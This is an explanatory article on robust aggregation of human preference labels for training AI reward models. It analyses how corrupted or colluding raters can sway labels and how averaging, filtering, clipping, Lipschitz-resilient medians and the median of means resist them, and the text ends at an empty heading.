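# Median-of-means aggregation of human preference labels: resistance to corrupted raters and its limits

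## What are preference labels, and what can a few bad raters do to them?

Median-of-means aggregation is a way of averaging data that limits the influence of a corrupted minority. The analyst splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the block averages, so a few corrupted blocks cannot determine the result. The method might help in training AI language models, which depends in part on people judging which of two answers is better. AI companies buy these judgments in bulk, often through vendors who recruit thousands of people, and some of those people are careless or dishonest.

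### From a judgment to a trained model

A preference label is a judgment by one person, the rater, of which of two answers to a prompt is better. The label may be binary (A or B) or graded. For the dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters chose among six grades, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so raters could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

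People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for the answer's quality. The link between numbers and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is taken to be

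P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label pulls on the difference with a strength equal to 1 minus the chance the model gave to the rater's choice. When the model gives A an 88% chance, a label for A pulls with strength 0.12, and a label for B pulls the other way with strength 0.88. A surprising label therefore has more effect than an expected one, whoever gave it, but no label can pull with a strength greater than 1.

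The formula assumes that each label is an honest random draw from the population, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) spells out. If 70% of people would prefer A, a label favors A with probability 0.7. Labels from corrupted raters don't follow this assumption.

Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. In one common procedure, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, the model's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model trained on their English-language labels, but only to 69.8 with one trained on the multilingual labels. The two sets of labels differ in prompts, size and raters, so the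 gap isn't evidence about corruption, but it does show how much the language model's performance depends on the labels. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels.

Errors pass down the same chain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the last step can enlarge them, because the language model is rewarded for whatever the reward model has learned, including its biases. A bias that shifts the score by a fraction of a point can become a consistent behavior in the finished model.

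### Many raters, few per item

Three public datasets show roughly what data an aggregation method has to work with. Throughout the theory, n is the number of raters and m is the number of labels each rater gives.

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Raters per pair | Raters (n) | Labels per rater (m) | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 3.41 on average | about 1,000 | about 75 | five-point score for each answer |
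| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3 to 5 | over 6,400 | roughly 19 to 32 | −3 to 3, no zero |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | 189 | about 225 | five points, tie allowed |

The rater counts for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The range for HelpSteer3-Preference comes from simple division over the released pairs, and the true average is somewhat higher because the developers discarded some pairs. For HelpSteer2, the 75 probably counts scored answers, not pairs. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports 21,362 scored answers, which at 3.41 raters each comes to about 73 per rater. If so, the number of pairs per rater would be nearer 37. For MultiPref, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives around 180 labels per rater, but 10,461 pairs with four labels each,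 divided among 189 people, comes to 221.

All three datasets have many raters, but only a few judge any one pair. A small group of bad raters can therefore judge many pairs while rarely outnumbering the honest raters on any of them. Suppose that ten of MultiPref's 189 raters colluded and that pairs were assigned to raters at random. About a fifth of all pairs would have at least one colluder among their four raters, but only 1.4%, or about 150 pairs, would have two or more.

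Honest raters also disagree a great deal, so a single dissenting label is weak evidence that a rater is corrupted. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences, meaning real splits over which answer was better, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They traced most of the splits to taste or ambiguous prompts.

### Who the bad raters are

In robust statistics, a corrupted rater is one whose labels may be anything, for any reason. This definition deliberately allows for the worst case. In practice the reason matters, because it determines the direction of the errors and whether many raters err together.

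Careless raters are the mildest case. Liu and colleagues model inattentive raters as reading properly on some items and picking A or B with equal probability on the rest. Such labels pull every preference toward an even split without favoring either side. Zhang, Pang and colleagues simulate lazy raters who do favor a side, giving the dataset's most common label on 90% of items and choosing at random on the others.

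Automated raters paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Each label may look sensible, even better than a tired person's, but the labels resemble one another. Zhang, Pang and colleagues had five language models label the same items and found that separate runs of a single model stayed correlated even after controlling for another run of that model. A hundred raters who have never met but use the same chatbot can therefore behave much like a coalition.

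Colluding raters are either people who coordinate on purpose or one person with several accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in accounts on Outlier, a platform for AI training work. Its reporters watched a broker start to open an account using a borrowed Spanish phone number and a Spanish IP address, but the reporters ended the attempt when the platform asked for a photo ID. Where this trade is common, there are fewer people than accounts.

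Strategic raters, who want a particular outcome, are the hardest kind to catch. They may answer honestly on most items to keep their standing and lie on the few they care about. Liu and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work in which raters try to pull the combined result toward their own view by misreporting how strongly they prefer an answer.

There is good evidence that several of these kinds of bad rater exist, but very little about how many there are. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors who review ChatGPT's answers had lost their jobs for letting AI do the reviewing. Some of the projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but the article gives no more precise figure. An internal document barred the staff who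 check this work from using AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and told them to judge the overall pattern. They look for repetitive wording and suspicious speed, but a bare preference label has no wording to inspect. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer to sabotage the training, so one person can be responsible for both carelessness and sabotage in the same job.

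An earlier case concerns Scale AI, the vendor that supplied the raters for HelpSteer2. According to Futurism, internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* describe large amounts of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024 in a program to train Google's AI systems, including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text. In many cases the spammers still got paid. The documents mostly describe written work, so they show that spam can get past a large vendor's checks but don't show how common it is among preference labels.

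The existing figures don't measure the share of corrupted raters, written ε. Zhang, Pang and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used language models to write summaries. Liu and colleagues cite noise above 20% in many preference datasets, but that noise includes honest disagreement. Anyone calculating with ε therefore has to assume a value, and 5% or 10% are only plausible guesses.

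There is also no sharp line between corrupted and honest raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one rater had scored nearly identical exchanges twice. In PRISM, a dataset with ratings on a 100-point scale, the median rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points on 56% of such pairs. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Pooled over all raters, the rate was only 20%, so those with many repeated pairs must have been more consistent, and the median rests on few observations per person. Even so, unreliability seems common among ordinary raters. It can also skew scores in one direction. In a second dataset, on how harmful various requests are, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed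 the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

### How much damage they do

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a first estimate of how much a few bad raters can change the result. If 80% of honest raters prefer A to B, the fitted lead for A settles at ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, with many labels. If 10% of all raters are corrupted and choose at random, support for A falls to 77% and the lead to 1.21. If they all vote for B instead, support falls to 72% and the lead to 0.94. A still wins comfortably in both cases. On a closer pair, where 55% of honest raters prefer A, random votes from the corrupted raters leave A ahead with 54.5%, but coordinated votes for B reduce A's support to 49.5%, and B wins.

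An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) points to the same conclusion. Wu reversed a chosen share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and trained two reward models on the result. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both small by current standards. With 10% of labels reversed at random, the smaller model's accuracy in picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. These percentages are shares of labels, not raters. A rater who flips a coin contradicts their own honest judgment only half the time, so about 20% of raters would have to flip coins to reverse 10% of the labels.

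That is reassuring about careless raters, but much less so about deliberate ones. Wu also reversed 30% of the labels in a targeted way. The reward signal stayed largely intact when the reversals fell on the clearest pairs, but was almost gone in both models when they fell on the closest calls. A strategic rater therefore has a strong reason to concentrate on close calls, where a contrary label also attracts the least suspicion.

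The harm can be hard to detect from the corrupted reward model's own scores. Wu had each corrupted model pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers, then judged the picks with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. At 50% reversal, the picks were no better than random ones, yet the corrupted model's scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

### Why averages are fragile

The usual starting point for combining labels is the mean, the sum of the scores divided by their number. Suppose five raters score an answer 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The mean is 2, and so is the median, the middle score when they are sorted. The variance, which measures spread, is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.8. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.9.

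Now suppose one of the raters who gave a 1 enters 300 instead, which is an outlier, a score far from the rest. The mean rises to 61.8, far above any honest rater's score. In order, the scores are now 1, 2, 3, 3 and 300, so the median moves only from 2 to 3 and stays within the range of honest scores. If the rater enters 300,000, the mean rises above 60,000, but the median is still 3.

Statisticians measure the contrast by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. If scores have no limit, a single one can do this to a mean, so the breakdown point is one in five for the mean of five scores and one in a thousand for the mean of a thousand. Two corrupted scores can't move the median of five arbitrarily far, but three can. In large samples the median's breakdown point is one half, and no sensible estimate of a typical value can do better,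 because beyond one half most of the scores are corrupted.

Preference labels rarely permit a score of 300. On a scale from −3 to 3, one rater in five can shift the mean by at most 6/5, or 1.2 points, and a binary label allows a smaller shift. The limited scale prevents the very large error that makes the median look so good in this example. Each corrupted rater can still shift the mean by a limited amount, and many of them can shift it in the same direction.

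## How are raters' scores combined now, and how far can one rater move the result?

Developers usually train on labels combined by voting, discarding labels that look wrong, or limiting extreme scores, rather than on a simple average for each pair. Each of these rules gives a bad rater a different amount of influence.

### Averages and votes

The average is the natural baseline for comparison. On a scale from −3 to 3, one rater can move it by at most 6 points divided by the number of raters, so a corrupted share ε can move it by at most 6ε, or 0.6 points if ε is 10%. The shift is that large only if the corrupted raters all give one extreme and the honest raters all give the other. If the honest average is 0, the same 10% can move it by at most 0.3 points.

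A majority vote counts only which answer each rater prefers, not how strongly, so one rater can change the result only when the others are evenly split. In a large pool where a share p of honest raters prefers answer A, a coalition voting for B wins once its share of all raters, ε, exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). This threshold is about 9% if p is 55%, 17% if p is 60%, and 37.5% if p is 80%.

One rater can change the result more easily on a small panel. Suppose again that 80% of honest raters prefer A. The majority vote of three honest raters drawn at random is A with probability 0.896. If someone who always votes for B replaces one of them, A needs both of the other votes, which happens with probability 0.64. The chance of the wrong label rises from about 10% to 36%, and no one can detect the bad rater from the votes alone. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset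 in which three raters judge whether a post is hateful or offensive, and notes that a 2–1 split could mean that one rater misread the post.

With five raters, the result still depends a good deal on chance. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five for each request in their dataset of harm ratings and took the majority verdict, without planting any corrupted raters. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

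### Keeping the labels that agree

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use a more elaborate rule to keep outlying labels from distorting the average. In HelpSteer2, raters scored each answer from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues started with three raters and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2, then kept the three scores that agreed most. The vendor also removed the work of raters whom it considered "untrusted" or who kept disagreeing with others. Finally, the team dropped the samples whose remaining scores still differed by more than 2, which were about 10% of the total. The finished dataset excludes roughly half of all the annotations collected.

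Removing a rater altogether works best against careless raters, because someone who clicks at random builds up a record of disagreement. It works less well against a strategic rater who is honest on most items and so has an ordinary record. Comparing individuals was also difficult because, with about 1,000 raters, any two rarely judged the same set of items.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair on the scale from −3 to 3 and processed them as follows:

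1. If any rater marks "neither response is valid", remove the pair.
2. Otherwise keep the three labels that agree most with each other.
3. If those three differ by more than 2, remove the pair.
4. If not, average them and round to the nearest whole number.

Pairs that round to 0 stay in the published data, but the team left them out of reward model training.

The rule comes from an earlier dataset, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3. Their spread, the highest label minus the lowest, is 4, so the rule excludes the pair. The calculations below assume that the three labels that agree most are those with the smallest spread.

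The rule works very well when honest raters agree. Suppose three honest raters give 1, 2 and 2, and two corrupted raters each give −3. The plain average is −0.2, which slightly favors the wrong answer. The filter keeps only 1, 2 and 2, and the label becomes 2.

The filter can also backfire. Suppose three honest raters give −3, −1 and 1, and two colluders both give 3. The honest average is −1, a slight preference for the first answer. The three closest labels are 1, 3 and 3, with a spread of exactly 2, so the filter keeps the pair. Their average is 2.33, and the label becomes 2, meaning that the second answer is better. The plain average of all five labels is 0.6 and the median is 1. All three methods favor the second answer, but the filter does so most strongly because it discards two honest labels and keeps both false ones. Without the colluders, the filter would have dropped the pair, since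 −3, −1 and 1 have a spread of 4.

The filter favors the labels that are closest together, so colluders can exploit it by giving identical labels. Two colluders who both give 3 need only one honest label of 1 or more for the filter to keep their labels, unless the honest labels are closer together. If 10% of raters colluded and raters were assigned at random, about 8% of pairs with five raters would have two or more colluders. If 5% colluded, the figure would be 2.3%.

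One rater can sometimes move the label across the whole scale. If four raters give −3, −3, 3 and 3, a fifth can make the label −3 or 3 by giving that score. The median moves just as far, while the average moves only from −0.6 to 0.6.

A single rater can also delete a pair. One "neither response is valid" label removes the pair on a panel of any size, and on a panel of three, a label that differs from another by more than 2 also removes it. If 5% of raters marked everything invalid, they would remove 14% of three-rater pairs and 23% of five-rater pairs. Those raters would be easy to spot, but a rater who used the option only on one topic, to remove pairs where the "wrong" answer was winning, would be much harder to catch.

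How much the strength of the final label matters depends on the training method. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares the data for direct preference optimization, uses only the label's sign. A negative label makes the first answer the preferred one, and a positive label the second. Labels of 1 and 2 have the same effect, so a coalition gains only by pushing a label across zero. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying each pair's contribution to the training loss by the strength of its label, from 1 to 3. Their reward model then scored 92.7 on the benchmark RewardBench, against 91.5 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. This gives developers a reason to use strength, but it also gives the false 2 in the example twice the weight of a 1.

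The evidence offered for the filter is that it raises agreement between raters. On HelpSteer2-Preference, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after filtering, and to 0.878 once the team had also dropped the pairs that rounded to 0. But discarding labels that disagree with the rest raises agreement even if the discarded labels were right. In the example, the surviving labels 1, 3 and 3 agree fairly well. Outsiders can't easily check what a different rule would have produced for HelpSteer3, because NVIDIA publishes individual labels from at most three raters per pair.

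### Trimming and clipping

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest labels before averaging. Unlike the HelpSteer filter, it cuts equally from both ends, no matter where the labels cluster. For the labels −3, −1, 1, 3 and 3, dropping one from each end leaves −1, 1 and 3, which average 1. If it drops at least as many labels from each end as there are corrupted raters, those raters can't push the result outside the range of the honest labels.

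A clipped mean includes every rater's score but replaces any score beyond a set limit with the limit itself. An extreme score therefore affects the result only as much as a score at the limit would.

A coalition of raters can move the result under either rule. Suppose honest scores are spread evenly between −3 and 3, so their average is 0, and 10% of all raters are corrupted and give the same high score. The table shows how far they move each result.

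| Rule | Corrupted raters all give 3 | Corrupted raters all give 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.30 | 30 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% cut from each end | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Clipped mean, limits −3 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Clipped mean, limits −1 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The trimmed mean removes every corrupted score, but it also removes the lowest ninth of the honest scores and none of the highest, which raises the average of the rest to 0.33. Trimming helps greatly when a rater can enter 300, but on a scale that stops at 3, it does slightly worse in this case than no protection. In large samples, the trimmed mean's error rates are among the best possible, and a later section covers them alongside those of the median of means.

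The tighter clip looks best in the table only because the honest average happens to be at its center. If every honest rater gave 2, limits of −1 and 1 would make the result 1 even with no corrupted raters. A clipped mean therefore needs a sensible center and radius. If these are chosen from the data, the corrupted raters help determine them.

### Lipschitz resilience

The breakdown point is little help in choosing between these rules. Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, object that it measures only whether someone can push a result arbitrarily far, not whether they can manipulate it by a smaller amount. On a bounded scale, no one can push a result arbitrarily far, so smaller manipulation is the only kind possible.

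They build on an alternative that came out of work on Tournesol, an open platform for rating YouTube videos. Users choose two videos and move a slider to show which one deserves wider recommendation (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021, *Tournesol*). Anyone can sign up, so fake accounts are a constant danger. Most videos also have few raters, and some may have no honest ones. A median doesn't protect a video whose only rater is malicious, because that rater's score is the median.

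*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) defines a guarantee that doesn't depend on an honest majority. It calls a rule for combining scores L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one rater's scores changes the result for any item by at most L. F malicious raters can then move a result by at most F × L, even if they outnumber the honest ones.

The mean fails this test when scores have no limit. If N raters score an item, any one of them can make the average equal any number x by entering N × x minus the sum of the other scores. The median fails too, even with a million raters. Suppose half of them give 0 and the other half give 2L. Every value from 0 to 2L is then a median, and Allouah and colleagues break the tie by taking the one nearest zero. One more rater who enters 2L moves the median from 0 to 2L, which is more than L. The same example works for every L, so the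 median fails whatever limit is chosen. On a scale from −3 to 3, one rater can't move any rule's result by more than 6, so the guarantee is useful only if L is well below 6.

Their remedy starts with a quadratically regularized median:

QRMed_L = the value z that minimizes z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θᵢ|,

where θᵢ is the score from rater i. Without the first term, this is the ordinary median. Each rater pulls z toward their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is. The first term acts like a spring that pulls z back toward zero with a force of z/L. A single rater can therefore hold z no further than L from zero, and adding a rater to any existing group moves z by at most L. As L grows, the spring weakens and the result approaches the ordinary median.

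This protection also limits the influence of honest raters. If L is 0.1 and five raters all give 3, their combined pull of 5 moves z only to 0.5, and it would take 30 unanimous raters to reach 3. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues accept as a tradeoff that the result may differ from a score all raters agree on, and that adding a constant to every score doesn't add the same constant to the result.

To get closer to a true average, Allouah and colleagues use the regularized median as the center of a clipped mean:

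LRMean_L = the average of all N scores after clipping them to the range c ± L × N/4, where c = QRMed_{L/4}.

The radius grows with the number of raters because each rater's share of the average shrinks, so a more distant score in a larger group does no more harm than a closer score in a smaller one. The proof shows that one extra rater can move the result by at most L by adding three effects. The radius grows by L/4, the center moves by at most L/4, and the rater's own clipped score shifts the average by at most L/2.

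With enough raters, the clipping range covers every score and the result is exactly the plain average. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ, this is guaranteed once N reaches 8Δ/L. On a scale from −3 to 3, that takes 24 raters if L is 1 and 240 if L is 0.1. With five raters, it is guaranteed only if L is at least 4.8, which gives hardly any protection on a scale that spans six points.

The five labels from the earlier example show what happens below that number. With L set to 1, the three honest labels alone (−3, −1 and 1) give a clipped mean of −0.5. Adding the two colluders' labels raises it to 0.4. This shift of 0.9 points is smaller than the plain average's shift of 1.6, but it still turns the result from negative to positive, so the colluders reverse the training label if training uses only its sign.

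### Simulations and use on Tournesol

Allouah and colleagues built these pieces into a full voting method, Mehestan, which also deals with differences in how people use a scale, such as when one person's 3 is another's 1. Preference labels may have a similar problem. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels managed by Scale AI were most common near −2 and 2, while those from a second vendor, Translated, clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that either the vendors train raters differently or the second group had easier prompts.

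Mehestan first rescales each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then compares raters on the items they share and uses the clipped mean to estimate how much to scale and shift each person's scores. Finally, it combines the adjusted scores for each item with the regularized median. Because a malicious rater can affect how other people's scores are adjusted, Mehestan needs the clipped mean in the middle steps as well as a robust rule at the end.

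Allouah and colleagues ran their experiments on artificial data with 150 raters and 300 items. They drew a true score for each item from a normal distribution and gave each honest rater a random personal scale. Honest raters scored only a random selection of items. To spread the missing scores unevenly, half of the raters scored none of the top 20% of items and the other half scored none of the bottom 20%. They measured success by the correlation between the final scores and the true ones, averaged over 20 runs.

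The experiments compared four methods: a plain median for each item, a median taken after rescaling each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, and Mehestan with L either set to 0.1 or unlimited. The plain median failed to recover the true scores because it ignores differences in how raters use the scale. Without malicious raters, both versions of Mehestan did well once raters scored enough items, and the limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly. When the data were sparsest, the rescaled median did better than Mehestan, probably because too few raters had items in common for Mehestan to compare them.

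In the attack, the malicious raters all submitted the same random scores and rated every item, while each honest rater scored only about 8% of the items. If 15 of the 150 raters were malicious, a typical item would have 15 malicious scores and about 11 honest ones. Mehestan with L at 0.1 withstood this attack better than the version with no limit, which did poorly. Further runs used true scores drawn from other distributions. When these included a few extreme values, every method did worse, and the stretched median declined much more than Mehestan.

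These results support limiting each rater's influence when bad raters are far more active than honest ones. They don't isolate the effect of the clipped mean, because changing L alters several steps of Mehestan at once. The attackers also entered random scores rather than the most damaging ones, and none of the data were human preference labels.

Mehestan's theoretical guarantee also requires far more raters than preference datasets have. Mehestan is guaranteed to recover preferences that all raters share if each item has at least (8/L) × R² raters, where R is the largest gap between true scores divided by the smallest. For whole-number scores from −3 to 3, R is 6, so an L of 0.1 would require 2,880 raters per item. This condition is sufficient but very cautious, since the simulations often succeeded with 150 raters in total.

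Tournesol has run a modified version since September 2023. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) explains that Lipschitz resilience isn't enough on an open platform. Even if each account can move a score by at most 0.1 (L = 0.1), a thousand fake accounts could together move it by 100. The platform therefore gives more weight to people who have email addresses from trusted organizations or whom other users vouch for. Accounts without enough trust still count, but their combined extra weight on any video can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight.

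Tournesol computes its final scores with a variant of the regularized median, rather than the clipped mean, that targets the 20th percentile of raters' scores, with L set to 0.1. This favors videos that most people consider good over videos that half love and half hate. Hoang and colleagues tested the whole system on artificial users, with the untrustworthy ones judging items opposite to the general preference. A small L made the system more resilient, but a larger one made it more accurate when most users were trustworthy. By the time of their report, more than 10,000 active users had entered over 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos, so the method can run at scale, but they don't report any measurement of how well it has resisted real attacks.

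Unlike the HelpSteer datasets, Tournesol first turns all of one person's comparisons into a single score for each video, then combines these scores across people. Its founders call the principle "one contributor, one unit force". In the version running since 2023, comparing a video more times makes a person's score for it more certain and so gives that score more influence on the result, up to a maximum set by the person's voting weight. HelpSteer combines labels separately for each pair, so a rater who labels ten times as many pairs influences ten times as much of the training data.

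## How does the median of means work?

Unlike clipping and trimming, which change or drop individual scores, the median of means keeps every score as it is. Because it averages the scores in blocks, an extreme score can badly distort only its own block's average, which is one of the K values that go into the median.

### The procedure

1. Shuffle the n scores.
2. Split them into K blocks of equal size, B = n/K.
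3. Average each block.
4. Return the median of the K averages.

Shuffling matters because scores often arrive in batches, for instance from one vendor or one day, and a block made of a single batch may not resemble the rest. If K doesn't divide n, some blocks hold one more score than others. An odd K avoids a choice between two middle values.

Suppose fifteen raters score an answer out of 10, and one of them types 700 instead of 7. After shuffling, the five blocks might look like this:

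| Block | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 7, 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 8, 6, 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 4, 700, 7 | 237 |
| 4 | 5, 9, 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 6, 4, 5 | 5 |

In order, the averages are 5, 6, 7, 7 and 237, so the median of means is 7. The plain average of all fifteen scores is 52.4, and without the typo it would have been 6.2. The typo raised the median of means from 6 to 7, but typing 7 million instead of 700 would not have raised it any further.

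The result also depends on the number of blocks. With the scores in the same order, one block (the plain average) gives 52.4, three blocks of five give 6.4, five blocks give 7, and fifteen blocks of one (the plain median) give 6. Three blocks happen to come closer to 6.2 than five do here, but unlike five blocks, they would not have withstood a second typo in another block.

The plain median also did well in this example, but it estimates the middle score, which can be far from the mean. If 60% of raters give 4 and 40% give 9, the mean is 6 but the median is 4. Averages of 25 such raters mostly fall within about half a point of 6, and so does the median of those averages.

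### Why the result is rarely far off

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a short proof for clean data. The proof assumes that the scores are independent draws from one population, which can have any shape as long as it has a mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The proof first bounds the error of a single block. The average of B independent scores has a standard deviation of σ/√B, the block noise. By Chebyshev's inequality, any quantity lies more than t standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/t². For t = 2, this follows from the definition of variance as the average squared distance from the mean. An outcome more than two standard deviations away has a squared distance of more than four times the variance. If more than a quarter of outcomes were that far out, they alone would push the average above the variance,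 which is impossible. Each block average therefore misses μ by more than 2σ/√B with probability at most 1/4.

If more than half of the block averages are within 2σ/√B of μ, the median of all the block averages is too.

That is unlikely, because on average no more than K/4 blocks miss, and the blocks are independent. It is like tossing a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time and getting heads on at least half of K tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such a count strays from its expected value, gives

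P(|median of means − μ| > 2σ/√B) ≤ e^(−K/8).

The bound falls exponentially as K grows. It is 37% for 8 blocks, 5% for 24, and about 1 in 22,000 for 80. To keep the chance of failure below a chosen δ, set K to 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up. Since B = n/K, the guarantee becomes, apart from rounding,

|median of means − μ| ≤ σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, K is 24, and the error is at most 9.8σ/√n. With 2,400 raters and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each block holds 100 raters and the error is at most 0.3 points.

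This bound is conservative. Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly, instead of using Hoeffding's inequality, gives a 0.7% chance of failure with 24 blocks. Nine blocks are enough to keep the chance of failure just under 5%, which reduces the guaranteed error bound to 6σ/√n.

Other published proofs use different numbers of blocks. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, need only three for 95% confidence, but their error bound is a loose 15.4σ/√n. Three are enough because the proof allows each block average to be off by up to 5.4 times the block noise, a limit it exceeds at most 3.4% of the time. Diakonikolas (2026), in *Solving Stochastic Fixed-Point Equations with High Probability*, uses 14 blocks for a bound of 10.4σ/√n. *Certifying localizable quantum properties with constant sample complexity* (2025) gets 9.0σ/√n with about the same number. The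 theory for clean data therefore leaves the choice of K fairly open, and the number of contaminated blocks to allow for is a separate consideration.

### Sub-Gaussian error

The formula is useful mainly because δ appears only inside a logarithm, so requiring much greater confidence increases the error bound only slightly. The plain average has this property when scores follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Its error is then at most σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n). An estimator has sub-Gaussian error if it achieves this bound, up to a constant factor, for every population with a finite variance.

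Unlike the plain average, the median of means does this. When the variance is known only to be finite, Chebyshev's bound of σ/√(nδ) is essentially the best guarantee for the plain average. The table compares the guaranteed errors in units of σ/√n.

| Chance of failure (δ) | Plain average, any population | Median of means, any population | Plain average, Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
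| 0.1% | 31.6 | 14.9 | 3.9 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 21.0 | 5.4 |

At 95% confidence, the plain average has the better guarantee, and the median of means overtakes it only above about 99.4%. In *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, Hsu and Sabato (2013) report simulations that showed improvements over the plain average on heavy-tailed data, but they also say that the large constants restrict the gains to cases that need very high confidence.

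Heavy-tailed data contain extreme values that are rare but large enough to shift the average. For example, if nearly every value is 0 but one in 100,000 is 1,000, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 3.2. A sample of 1,000 values has a 1% chance of including a 1,000, which would raise the plain average to about 1. With Gaussian data with the same standard deviation, the average would be off by more than 0.26 only 1% of the time. If the sample containing the 1,000 is split into 25 blocks of 40, one block averages 25 and the others average 0, so the median of means is 0, which is 0.01 from the true mean.

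No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all such populations. Devroye and colleagues show that the constant in front of σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) can't be below √2 when δ is small. The constant in Lugosi and Mendelson's bound is √32, four times as large. In *Optimality in Mean Estimation*, Dang, Lee and colleagues take any population with a finite variance and, for a large enough sample, construct a second one with a different mean that can't be reliably distinguished from the first using the sample. An estimator that beats the sub-Gaussian rate by a large factor on one can't do so on the other, so the limit isn't confined to a few awkward populations.

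### Where the method came from

Several researchers invented the method independently. It appears in Nemirovsky and Yudin's 1983 textbook on optimization and in a 1986 paper by Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani on generating random combinatorial structures. Alon, Matias and Szegedy later used it to summarize data streams too large to store. Diakonikolas notes that the name came later.

In computer science, the problem was randomized algorithms that usually give a good answer but sometimes a very bad one. None of this work was about dishonest people. Jerrum and Sinclair, working on approximate counting, describe how to fix this by running the algorithm repeatedly and taking the median of the results. By the proof above, if each run has a 3/4 chance of being close enough, 111 runs reduce the chance of a bad final answer to less than one in a million. Diakonikolas calls this "boosting" a weak estimator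 and uses it in 2026 to get reliable starting estimates for an algorithm that works from noisy measurements.

Statisticians used the median of means to deal with heavy tails. Hsu and Sabato distinguish their aim from that of robust statistics, which tries to recover an uncontaminated population. They want to estimate the mean of the population that produced the data, including its extreme values. A corrupted rater's labels, however, should not count toward the average. The median of means can help with both problems, but the bound e^(−K/8) assumes that every block is honest, so extending it to corrupted raters requires a further argument.

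### What more blocks cost

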